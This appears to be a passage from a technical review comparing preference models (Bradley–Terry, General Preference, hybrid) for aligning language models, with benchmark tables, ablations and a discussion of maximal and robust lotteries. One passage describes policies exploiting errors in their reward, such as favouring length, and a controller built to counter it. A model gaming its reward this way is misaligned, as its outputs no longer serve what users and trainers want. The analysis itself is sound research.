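| Preference model and training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08 / 40.56 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.25 / 41.14 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
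| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.00 / 40.62 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| Hybrid, dynamic schedule | 44.75 / 41.90 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

Under the same training method, the hybrid scored above Bradley–Terry in all six comparisons, though two of the leads were tiny. The General Preference Model had no clear advantage over Bradley–Terry. It was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, ahead once and behind once on Arena-Hard, and behind both times on MT-Bench. The large drop in length-controlled win rate that Zhang and colleagues found did not reappear.

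Many of these differences are too small to interpret. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. Comparing two policies on the same prompts removes some of that noise. However, results could also vary with the random seed used in training, and the table has only one run per setting.

The dynamic schedule produced the best AlpacaEval scores, but this is poor evidence that cycles help, because the schedule keeps the cyclic part below half its normal weight in all three rounds. The policy did better when the cyclic part counted for less. With the 8B hybrid, the length-controlled win rate was 41.90% for the schedule that puts the ranking first, 40.62% for constant weights, and 38.66% for the reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone.

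Higher accuracy on a preference benchmark did not reliably produce a better policy. The 8B hybrid was about 13 points more accurate than the 2B hybrid on RewardBench 2, but policies trained with the 2B hybrid scored higher on AlpacaEval under both training methods.

The researchers also used the 2B preference models to train a stronger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 38.38% to 48.79% with Bradley–Terry and SPPO, and to 52.20% with the hybrid and the dynamic schedule. The two results differ in both preference model and schedule, so the 3.4-point difference could come from either.

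One human annotator agreed with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 88% of 500 AlpacaEval pairs. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini judged the third-round policies trained with the 8B preference models, Bradley–Terry remained last and the hybrid with the dynamic schedule remained first. The gap between them ranged from 0.9 to 3.1 points, depending on the judge. The result is therefore not specific to one judge, although all three are OpenAI models and may share biases.

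### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues report a much larger difference. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on fresh responses at every step, with either a Bradley–Terry reward or a three-plane General Preference Model. With 8B preference models and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 41.92% for Bradley–Terry and 56.51% for their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning. Their method's answers were also about 15% shorter.

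The Bradley–Terry baseline uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. General Preference Reinforcement Learning keeps this update but replaces the single reward with the weighted sum over separately rescaled planes.

It also adds a controller that monitors each plane's share of the total variance in scores. A policy that learns to exploit one quality, such as length, tends to concentrate the variance in one plane. If the shares move too far from their starting values, the controller gives less weight to any plane whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

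Umer and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each one mattered.

| Version, with 8B preference models | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with GRPO | 41.92 |
| One plane | 44.21 |
| Three planes, rescaled together instead of separately | about 52.5 |
| Three planes, no controller | 52.84 |
| Full method | 56.51 |

The fairest comparison of preference models is between the first two rows. With one plane, the controller has nothing to balance because that plane always accounts for all the variance. Even one plane can represent a cycle, although Umer and colleagues describe this version's reward as Bradley–Terry-style. The one-plane version leads Bradley–Terry by 2.3 points, out of a total difference of 14.6.

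The rest of the gain comes from using several planes and from how the method combines them. That may be a real advantage, but it does not depend on cycles. A developer could train three ordinary reward models, one for each of three qualities, rescale them separately and add the same controller. Each model would still rank the responses without cycles. None of the five baselines is built this way, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of expressing cycles from the benefit of having several rewards.

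The Bradley–Terry baseline was also evaluated after its score had peaked and fallen, because Umer and colleagues report all the reinforcement learning results after the third pass through the data. Their method had a controller to guard against this decline, but the baseline had no equivalent, such as stopping at its peak. Without the controller, the three-plane version declined too, and by the fifth pass it was 8.65 points behind the full method. A preference embedding alone therefore does not stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward.

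The full method also led on the other benchmarks. It scored 8.33 on MT-Bench, against 7.69 for Bradley–Terry under GRPO, and 1.3% against 0.8% on Arena-Hard v2, a difference of only two or three prompts out of 500. The paper's AlpacaEval results for SPPO and General Preference Optimization are identical to Zhang and colleagues' figures, so they are not a second test of those methods.

### What a win rate against one opponent measures

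AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every policy with one fixed opponent, whereas an equilibrium policy should do well against whichever opponent is hardest for it. The following table gives the win rates of three policies in the running example against each possible fixed opponent.

| Fixed opponent | Always C, the Bradley–Terry choice | Always B | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 40% | 50% |
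| Always B | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Always C | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry policy looks far better than the maximal lottery if the benchmark's opponent always answers A, and far worse if the opponent always answers B. Against any fixed opponent, some single response does as well as the best mixture, so this kind of test cannot show a need to randomise.

A more relevant measure is a policy's win rate against its worst opponent, using preferences that were not used to train the preference model. In the table, the maximal lottery does best on this measure. It would also help to know which responses receive positive probability in the fitted lottery (its support). If one response nearly always receives all the probability, the flexible model has few cycles among the top responses, and its result can differ from Bradley–Terry's mainly in which response is selected.

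Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports the fitted lottery's support or its worst-case loss under held-out preferences. Estimating the support would take little compute. Training in the hybrid study already samples five responses per prompt, and the preference model can give a probability for every pair, so a linear program could then find the lottery over those five responses.

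Even with these measurements, a trained policy could differ from the fitted equilibrium. The convergence theorems apply to an average over many rounds, while the experiments test single policies after at most three rounds. A poor result could therefore come from the preference model or from stopping the game early.

### A lottery over language models

Khalaf and colleagues report which options receive weight in a maximal lottery, but their options are language models rather than responses to one prompt. They use votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), without fitting a model that could remove cycles.

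The maximal lottery for the pooled votes gives all its weight to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because this is the only maximal lottery for these votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro must beat every other model on the list, so the votes have a Condorcet winner and no cycle at the top. A Bradley–Terry ranking of the same votes would also order the other models, which the lottery does not do. If that ranking also put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, its fitted lottery would be identical. However, Bradley–Terry does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first, as the 51–49 example showed.

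They then divide the votes into four groups according to the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro is strongest overall but does much worse in some languages. To address this, they propose a robust lottery, which chooses the probabilities p that maximise

min over groups g, min over opponents j, of Σ p(i) M_g(i, j), summed over all models i,

where M_g(i, j) is the margin of model i over model j in group g. The formula looks for the group and opponent that are worst for the lottery, then makes that worst result as good as possible. A linear program solves it.

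In the paper's example, two groups of users disagree only about systems 1 and 3. When the first group has 55% of the weight, the ordinary maximal lottery always chooses system 1, which wins only 20% of comparisons with system 3 in the second group. The robust lottery chooses system 1 two thirds of the time and system 2 one third of the time, and it wins at least 40% of comparisons with any system in either group.

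On the LMArena votes, the robust lottery divides its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Its worst win rate across the four language groups is substantially higher than the ordinary lottery's, including when Khalaf and colleagues limit the expected cost of running the chosen models. The robust lottery is expected to do better on this measure because it maximises the worst win rate, but the size of the gap shows how much the pooled result hides.

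The four-model mixture is evidence that groups disagree, but not that preferences form a cycle. Suppose there are only two models, and one group prefers the first by a margin of 0.6 while another prefers the second by the same margin. Two options cannot form a cycle, yet the robust lottery gives each model half the weight, which raises the worst win rate from 20% to 35%. Fitting a more flexible preference model to the pooled votes would not recover this mixture, because pooling averages away the difference between the groups.
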